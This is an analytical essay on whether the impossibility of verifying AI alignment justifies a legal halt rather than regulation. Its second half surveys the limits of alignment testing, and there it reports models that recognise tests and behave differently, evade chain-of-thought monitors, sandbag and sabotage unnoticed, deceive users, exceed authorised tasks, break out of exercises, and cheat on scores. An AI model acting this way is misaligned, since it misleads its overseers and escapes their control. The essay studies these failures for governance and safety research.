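# Unverifiable AI alignment as a reason to halt AI development rather than regulate it

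## The argument from unverifiable alignment to a halt

A halt is a legal stop to the development of more capable general AI. Its supporters also call it a ban, a pause, a moratorium or a prohibition. The alternative is regulation that lets development continue under conditions such as approval, disclosure, audit or liability. Some supporters of a halt argue that nobody knows how to check whether a very capable AI system is safe, and that a law allowing only safe systems therefore cannot work.

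In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which roughly means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The government does not think a ban is the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

"Safe" in this argument mostly means aligned. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its makers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Verifying alignment means gathering evidence of it that an outsider, such as a regulator, can rely on. Whether this is possible depends first on how developers make these systems.

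### Why a model's aims are not in its code

A programmer types the tax rate into a payroll program, so an inspector who doubts the program can find that line and read it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, outlines the different way developers make a modern AI model. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its "weight". Developers run large amounts of text, images or other data through the network. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better, and this repeats across a huge dataset. The patterns that the finished model relies on, from the edges in a picture to the style of a poem, come out of this process without anyone entering them by hand.

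Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the code humans write is fairly short and serves to adjust the model's numbers, called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An inspector with complete access would therefore get the code for adjusting the weights and an enormous table of the weights themselves, neither of which contains a line that states an aim. If the model lies to its users, the developer has no faulty line to correct and can only train it further and see whether it lies less.

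Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes find features in a model's weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, and even switch those features on. But they hold that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

Being unable to verify a model's aims does not show that they are bad, and regulators approve many products on the strength of trials without fully understanding how they work. For AI, however, the trials may be poor evidence too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. A drug works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a model that can recognize a test may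 behave differently during it.

### The five steps

With that background, the argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can verify that a sufficiently capable AI system is aligned.
2. A rule that permits only safe systems depends on that check.
3. If a regulator lets a misaligned system through, the mistake could be irreversible.
4. Inspectors can check a halt by other means, without judging the alignment of any system.
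5. Therefore only a halt is enforceable.

Steps 1 and 4 do not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of verification. Step 1 rules out verifying alignment, which means finding out what a system will do. Step 4 relies on verifying compliance, which means finding out whether a company or a state obeys a rule, such as a limit on the scale of training. For that, an inspector looks at chips, buildings, electricity and people.

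The literature uses "verification" both for checking that an AI system is aligned and for checking that a halt is being observed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities verifying that AI systems that supervise other AI are trustworthy, which is a question about alignment. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, verification means making sure that no dangerous development is under way. It adds that better checks of this kind would make a halt less burdensome, because more activities could continue. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) uses the first sense in its title and cites a work on verifying international agreements about AI, which uses the second. A reader who confuses the two might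 take successful chip tracking as evidence that a model is safe, or conclude that compliance with a treaty can't be verified because alignment can't be.

The blog post *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* comes closest to stating the argument in full. It supports step 2 with a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that lets AI development continue in certain authorised directions. The two governments would have to agree on which systems count as safe, but there are no tests that a system could pass to show it can be trusted not to "go rogue". Developers can also build a system specifically to fool a given test, so each side has a reason to favour tests that suit its own AI. The two governments may also want different things from a "safe" system. The agreement can fail at every point that requires judgement and negotiation.

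Step 3 explains why a regulator's mistake is worse with AI than with other products. Unsafe cars and medicines that are approved by mistake can be recalled. Yudkowsky argues that with systems much smarter than people there may be no second attempt, because such a system might conceal its intentions until nobody could stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute considers a similar worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", which Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cites in his case for a halt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Step 3 is a claim about what later systems could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of its time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, though they were improving in relevant areas.

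Step 4 is usually defended on the ground that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* adds that where large stocks of chips remain in authorised use, a state can renounce the agreement and have a more powerful model in months, or in days if adapting an existing one is enough. If the whole supply chain for the chips were gone, it argues, a violator would probably need years to rebuild it, and the other side could use that time to negotiate. This is a good argument, but it supports a much more drastic halt than most supporters of a halt propose.

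The argument is weakest at the word "only" in step 5. Steps 1 and 2 are objections to rules that require a system to be safe. Other rules can require a company to report incidents, guard its model weights against theft, carry insurance, or keep each training run under a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). An inspector can check all of these without knowing whether any model is aligned. A halt is the same kind of rule, since an inspector can check whether development has stopped. Step 5 therefore needs a further premise, that no rule short of a halt would bring the risk low enough.

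*Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* nearly concedes this. It ends with three positions that it calls coherent: that no international regulation would appreciably slow AI, that stopping would work but so would subtler approaches, and that only stopping would work. The blogger is unsure which is right but bets on the last. "Easier" in the title also means only that stopping is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if political obstacles are set aside, which a legislator cannot do. So someone could fully accept steps 1 to 4 and still reasonably remain unconvinced of step 5.

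### Three versions of the first step

People who say that nobody can verify alignment disagree about why, and the difference decides what sort of halt they can ask for.

Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that verifying AI alignment is impossible in principle. His Scientific American essay, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, relies on the work of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hunt reasons that safeguards can only be probabilistic, which is not enough because a superintelligence would exploit the smallest hole in them. When he put this to Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, Leike replied that the real world offers no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough". Leike has a point. Engineers can't be certain that a bridge is safe either, and Hunt needs a separate argument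 to show that adequate assurance is also out of reach for AI. His argument is that AI will become superintelligent more or less overnight, but that is a forecast and doesn't show that verification is impossible in principle.

Most of the politicians in the debate hold that verification is impossible with present knowledge. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no technical means of controlling superintelligent AI is foreseeable, and that voluntary evaluations by the AI Security Institute cannot protect the country. Lord Hunt wants a moratorium until there is scientific consensus that development can proceed safely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have drafted an international agreement, argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including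 any standards body that might be asked to certify it.

MIRI as an organisation goes further than the claim that alignment cannot be verified. It holds that if anyone builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is human extinction, which makes the lack of proof of alignment a secondary matter. Both positions support a halt, but MIRI's needs more evidence, and a better way to verify alignment would not by itself change it.

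If alignment is impossible to verify in principle, verifying it can't be the condition for ending a halt. Tamlyn Hunt's proposal to pause while humanity holds a debate is oddly mild given his premise that verification is impossible, since a debate wouldn't change that. If alignment can't be verified with present knowledge, the halt is temporary by design, and its supporters need to say what knowledge would be enough. If the claim is that disaster is the default, they need evidence for that. People tend to misjudge the case when they confuse these three claims. Critics refute the claim of impossibility in principle and think they have dealt with the whole case, and advocates defend the modest claim about present knowledge and then ask for a permanent ban. An adviser who hears "it can't be verified" should first ask which of the three the speaker means.

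### The moral claim and the factual claim

"We need proof before we build" can mean two things, and a person can accept either and reject the other. The moral claim is that extinction is bad enough, and the risk plausible enough, that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without very strong evidence of its safety. The factual claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if someone builds it without such evidence.

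Defenders of the factual claim argue that powerful AI will transform the world, so its effects will be either very good or very bad. They add that human values are intricate, and an outcome that gets them slightly wrong may lose most of what people care about, so bad outcomes far outnumber good ones. In their view, only something close to a proof could rule out all the bad ones. This reasoning is fairly strong if developers must write down a complete goal and hand it to a perfect optimiser. But developers have other options, and a system that learns its behaviour gradually should show milder failures, which people could notice, understand and fix, before fatal ones. Defenders reply that nothing guarantees this order. A system may pursue a goal close to the intended one, do well while it is weak, and go wrong only when it becomes clever enough to find where the two differ. Observing today's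 systems cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether those systems resemble later ones in the relevant way.

The moral claim requires a much lower probability of catastrophe than the factual claim does. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements. Taken at face value, they support the moral claim, but they are not evidence for the factual claim that catastrophe is the default, because someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it.

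Opponents of the moral claim say that earlier AI might reduce other dangers, including other risks of extinction, so delay also has victims. The claim also doesn't specify what counts as strong evidence. Researchers probably can't literally prove that "running this system will be beneficial", because someone would first have to define "beneficial" mathematically, and that step is informal and open to error. They might be able to prove something narrower, such as a bound on how often a system makes a certain kind of mistake. A legislator who accepts the moral claim is therefore asking for strong evidence, but not necessarily a mathematical proof.

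### Miotti's case against merely slowing down

The most visible advocate of prohibition in 2026 is Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts bills and lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States. He set out his reasons at length in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, which the online magazine Persuasion ran in June. An international prohibition is the only solution, he argues, because no technical solution is in sight that would keep humans in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. Engineers "grow" these systems out of data and do not know how they work inside. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens in a model. (It is hard to say what that is three per cent of. The remark is better evidence of a developer's candour than of a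 quantity.)

He then adds a reason that doesn't depend on verification. Even if one brilliant scientist solved the problem, another company or country could rush ahead without the solution. That risk would remain if alignment were perfectly verifiable, so a critic who answers only the point about verification has not addressed it.

For step 4, Miotti relies on the fact that few companies make advanced AI chips and large data centres are hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. Large data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images; the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti expects monitoring to remain possible only for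 a while, because better algorithms and more efficient chips could reduce the necessary resources within a few years until monitoring becomes impossible. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, Miotti responded in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a piece for the British broadcaster LBC, that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He proposed that states ban superintelligence at home, seek bilateral agreements, and use their control of the chip supply to deter everyone else. The ban would not apply to other AI, including AI for defence and science.

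Miotti's "nothing" is too strong on his own premises. He complains that capabilities are outrunning research into understanding and control, and if that is the problem, slowing capabilities would help the research catch up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, draws that conclusion and proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Miotti's position is stronger in a more modest form. A slowdown with no conditions still leads to superintelligence, whether or not anyone has solved the problem by then, and it might outlast the period in which monitoring works. A slowdown that required evidence of safety before development could pass a certain point would avoid the first objection, but it would need a check that is unavailable according to step 1.

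His description of what should be banned also raises a difficulty. In the LBC piece, he describes superintelligence as a swarm of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, the question becomes whether a given highly capable system would be uncontrollable. That is again the question of alignment, so a ban that depended on the answer would require the check it was meant to avoid.

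### Who disagrees, and with which step

Some critics deny that anyone has established the danger at all. A review in Lawfare of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, finds its central thesis unproven and dependent on three open questions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the complaint in their title, and add that they can find no standard argument to respond to. (They write for Mechanize, whose work, they report, critics expect to destroy the world.)

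Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks it is circular to demand proof of safety before superintelligence is built. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove it safe without first building it, and he fears that a ban would end with a consortium of governments building it in a sanctioned institution, which he considers the worst way to build it.

Others accept the danger but fear the consequences of a halt. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

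Others think inspection and containment can work. Business Today's *Microsoft President calls for greater safety oversight* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants stricter safety rules, legal liability and "emergency brakes", and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants contained systems with limits that people can test. A commenter under *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* makes a related argument that pays more attention to step 1. The commenter agrees that a handful of tests can't prove much, and concludes that the law should require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which independent reviewers would judge. On this view, not knowing how to assure AI is a reason to set the standard high, and if no company can meet it, development stops anyway.

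## What tests can show about a model's alignment

Reviewers of a safety case need evidence about the particular model, and most of that evidence currently comes from tests. Step 1 of the argument for a halt, that nobody can verify the alignment of a sufficiently capable system, therefore depends on how much tests can show. Researchers can watch what a model does in staged situations, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or examine the activity inside its network. They also check how well these methods work by trying them on models with deliberately planted faults.

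### What 10,000 clean runs prove

A behavioural test gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records what it does. Anthropic's broadest test of this kind is an automated audit. The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, involved 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model). With enough prodding the model did misbehave, mostly by producing sexual content, material for fake grassroots campaigns and answers about making illegal drugs. Behavioural tests are good at finding definite examples of misconduct that other people can try to reproduce.

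A clean result is harder to interpret than a failure. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on tasks where it could do something seriously wrong, and it never does. If the true chance of failure in each run is $p$, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is $(1-p)^{10000}$. That falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.0003, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails in at most about 3 runs in 10,000. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests have not ruled out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would produce about nine failures if 30,000 agents each made one run.

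Nine failures would be a nuisance if the agents exaggerated how much work they had finished, but a disaster if they sabotaged a power grid. If a failure must practically never happen, the developer would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound on its rate down to one in a million. An audit of 2,300 sessions would leave a bound of about 1.3 in 1,000 even if every session were clean.

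The calculation also treats runs as independent. Agents that run on the same model share the same weights, so whatever makes one fail may make many fail. Common Dreams recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an exercise and joined a large collective of agents in a cyberattack on the technology firm Hugging Face. An average failure rate per run is a poor guide to how likely such events are.

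Above all, the bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. If they leave out the situation in which the model misbehaves, even a million runs without misbehavior are no evidence of how the model will act in that situation.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests stop resembling use if the model can tell the two apart, and it often can. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, bring together the evidence. Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activity of its models. It found them in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models mention such suspicions less often. In one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote that it might be in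 a test in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts. (The percentages come from different tests, so the gap between 26 and 9 is only a rough indication of how much recognition goes unspoken.)

Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and the best evidence that it does comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025). In that study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to pursue aims covertly. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the work, the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested in the models' reasoning, and fell when they inserted such thoughts. So some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

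Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as $P_T - P_D$, where $P_T$ is how often a model shows some behaviour under test-like conditions and $P_D$ is how often it shows the same behaviour in use. They use two hypothetical models to prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference. One behaves well in every test-like context and badly in every use-like one, while the other behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator draws half the contexts from each kind and averages the results, both models score one half, even though the differential for good behaviour is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. An ordinary benchmark is even less informative about the differential, because all its contexts are test-like and its score does not include $P_D$.

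An example in the same work shows how this could affect a regulatory threshold. A model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the rule allows at most 10 per cent in use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use (a figure invented for the illustration), its true rate in use is 25 per cent, far over the limit it appears to meet comfortably. Measuring the real difference would require giving the model the same tasks in both kinds of context, and some tasks have no realistic version.

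Tests can still support some claims about a model. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it. If the temptation to misbehave is stronger in a test than it would be in real use, good behaviour in the test supports an upper limit on bad behaviour in use, as long as the model isn't behaving well because it has detected the test.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available models, examines whether apparent awareness is real or just a reaction to the format of the questions, and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two of Anthropic's measures for that model pointed in opposite directions, and the company seemed confident that one was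 wrong.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence that a model is aligned, but it is not evidence that the model is misaligned. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model improved on most alignment measures compared with its predecessor, and it mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Greater awareness may explain part of the improvement, since a model could behave better when it recognises a test. But a well-behaved model would also recognise more tests as it became more capable, and it would behave the same way whether or not it recognised them.

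### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many recent models work through a task in writing before answering, producing a text called a chain of thought. Monitoring this text can sometimes reveal why a model did something, which its actions alone may not show. OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

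The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these results mostly come from tests in which the model was instructed to evade its monitors, and says it found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning in innocent-looking text.

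The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two findings are hard to interpret together. If the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could mean that Astra revealed less there. If they depended only on its actions, the drop is stronger evidence that Astra behaved better. In either case, the comparison supports the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol on these tasks, but does not establish that it is aligned.

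Outside testing was less favourable to Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results can be right, since a model may improve over a broad range of tasks and still become more likely to do something dangerous in one of them. That one behaviour may matter more to a regulator than the average.

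Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped Transformers", a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so that it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. They worry less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. If that effort fails, inspectors will lose a source of evidence they have today. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

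### Looking inside, and checking the tools on planted faults

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, can provide evidence on questions that behaviour leaves open. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that it was overstepping. This makes it less likely that the actions were honest mistakes. However, such findings are interpretations, and for an ordinary model nobody has known correct answers to check them against.

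Researchers train a known fault into a model and see whether investigators can find it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that they call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies used in biology laboratories.

The best-known exercise is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging because it shows that auditors can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal. But one model and four teams are too few to establish a detection rate of 75 per cent. In a different exercise that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

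Human teams are scarce, and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each copy learned one behaviour, either from example conversations that show it or from documents that describe it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models, one for each combination. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew that there was something to find and could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

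| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from a ready-made automated audit | 30.9% |
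| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked from the outside, with no access to the model's internals, though interpretability did help in some cases. One group of models expressed scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable features. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the outside tools.

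The investigator's success also differed greatly between kinds of model, which the averages don't show. It succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs, averaged over all tools, on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on these no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Someone auditing a new commercial model wouldn't know which group it resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tools tested on only one kind of model can give false confidence.

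These percentages don't translate directly into what a national inspectorate could achieve. A stronger investigator with more time would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that further work on the tools would help. But narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually over a model's whole training. The investigator was also told that a fault existed, and would have made ten guesses even about a model without one. False alarms are possible too, since models under the "honesty" changes often admitted to misalignment they did not have. An auditor who finds a fault can check it by provoking the behaviour, but one who finds nothing has learned much less, because a tool that misses most of the faults in known cases will often find nothing in a faulty model.

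### What a developer's verdict rests on

Developers combine this evidence into an overall risk rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, bases its rating partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and found no new concerning alignment properties in it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

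Comparing a new model with one already in use is reasonable, and most industries make similar comparisons. It saves the developer from starting over each time, and real use of the older model adds evidence that no laboratory could produce. But any mistakes in the older model's assessment carry over to the new one. The comparison also works only while the new model is no more capable than the old one, and the argument for a halt is about more capable models.

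Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives more of the reasoning, in three claims. The first is about what to expect before the alignment assessment, based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard it is to produce a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The second is that the assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined the assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

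That last claim, which is important for step 1, relies on the model's limitations to answer the objection that a model might fool its examiners. As models become more reliable at complex tasks, the claim gets weaker and the developer has to replace it. The argument for Opus 4.6 may have been sound, but it would not carry over to a system that can do everything its examiners can.

### A model that failed

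On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

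Critics of the halt argument can fairly cite this case as evidence that alignment tests are not useless. The tests found a fault before the model's public release, and the company gave up a planned launch as a result. The finding still matters if the model noticed that it was in a test, because a model that misbehaves even then is unlikely to behave better in use.

The case shows that a test can refute alignment but cannot establish it. One confirmed example of deception proves that a model sometimes deceives users, but a model that answers honestly in every test may still deceive them in a situation nobody tried. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, so we can learn little from the case about how well tests would detect a model that deceived more skillfully.

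The asymmetry is a problem for strict regulators. If "aligned" means that a model never acts against its users' intentions, tests have already refuted the alignment of practically every leading model, including those that developers rate as low risk. Jain's "bar" is instead the level of misbehaviour that OpenAI will tolerate in a product. OpenAI also had to balance one fault against another. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at not giving up on difficult tasks, but a model that pushes through obstacles is more likely to push through ones that its user put there on purpose. OpenAI could measure the regression before it could explain it, which is to be expected when nobody wrote the system's behaviour line by line. The company now plans to investigate the cause.

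Tests before release also come too late for some problems. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, even though the agent was meant to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. The agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator that examined only finished products would not have examined an agent still in training.

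### Repairing known faults automatically

Developers who can find faults may also be able to repair them faster than new ones appear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers the most optimistic evidence for this. In the study, teams of five AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate evaluator held back one further benchmark that the agents did not know existed.

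The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement showed up on the hidden benchmark, in open-ended audits for almost every failure, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human safety researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the 28 humans had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

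In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on this data, the model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This setup is closer to what developers would need for superintelligence, where weaker systems would have to help align stronger ones, but Sonnet 5 is only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8.

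The improvements were partial. In comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed about 23 to 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found that optimising for one benchmark does not improve results on others, so a regulator who published a single official test would probably get models that do well on that test but not necessarily on others.

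A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of the cheating was minor, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and no cheating attempt became a reported result. But the monitor was an instance of Opus 4.8, like the agents it was watching, so it may share their blind spots.

The most important limit for step 1 is that the failures were "well-characterized", as the title says. Somebody had already named each one and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an automated researcher has nothing to work on if a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AIs doing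 it have no hidden agenda. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers will make systematic errors in such work, and if neither people nor other agents notice, a developer will believe that it has aligned its next model when it hasn't.

### From today's models to superintelligence

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. In his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is very worried about future ones. He considers the possibility that developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. If that is enough, results like those of Chen and colleagues are close to what is needed. He worries that alignment may be harder than that.

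He was blunter in a September 2026 post quoted by Common Dreams: "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the field is not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. His remark about the plan deserves weight because his job is to look for weaknesses in a leading developer's methods. However, it is one expert's testimony, and the word "yet" makes it a claim about present knowledge, so it does not support the claim that alignment is impossible to verify in principle.

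Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-wrote the paper on undetected errors. According to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, Irving thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects conditions to change sharply once models pass human intelligence. If he is right, even a long record of good test results from models below that level is weak evidence about models above it.

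The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports step 1 in a limited form. No existing test or combination of tests would let an outsider rely on the alignment of a system that can recognise tests and control what its examiners see. For weaker systems, tests can expose faults, compare versions and set an upper bound on the rate of common failures. These results are useful but do not verify alignment, so an adviser would be wrong to treat a good score as proof of safety or to dismiss tests because they cannot provide it.

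Step 1 lacks a point at which a system becomes "sufficiently capable". The report on Opus 4.6 suggests looking for it where a developer can no longer show that a model is unable to undermine its own assessment. Until then, the assessment provides some evidence of the model's alignment. An adviser can ask a developer to show that a model lacks this ability, and ask what will replace that evidence when the next model is too capable for the claim to hold.

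## What the impossibility theorems prove

The weaknesses of today's tests do not rule out a better method. Some researchers claim that verifying alignment is impossible in principle, based on theorems about what computers can calculate. The classical theorems are beyond dispute, but the task they rule out is much harder than the one a regulator faces.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish, and others run forever. Running a program until it finishes confirms that it does, but a program still running after a week might finish a minute later or never. Computer scientists call the task of predicting whether a program will finish on a given input the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

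Suppose a checker always predicts correctly whether a program will finish or run forever. A programmer can then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the prediction is "finishes", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program whichever answer it gives, so no checker can always be right.

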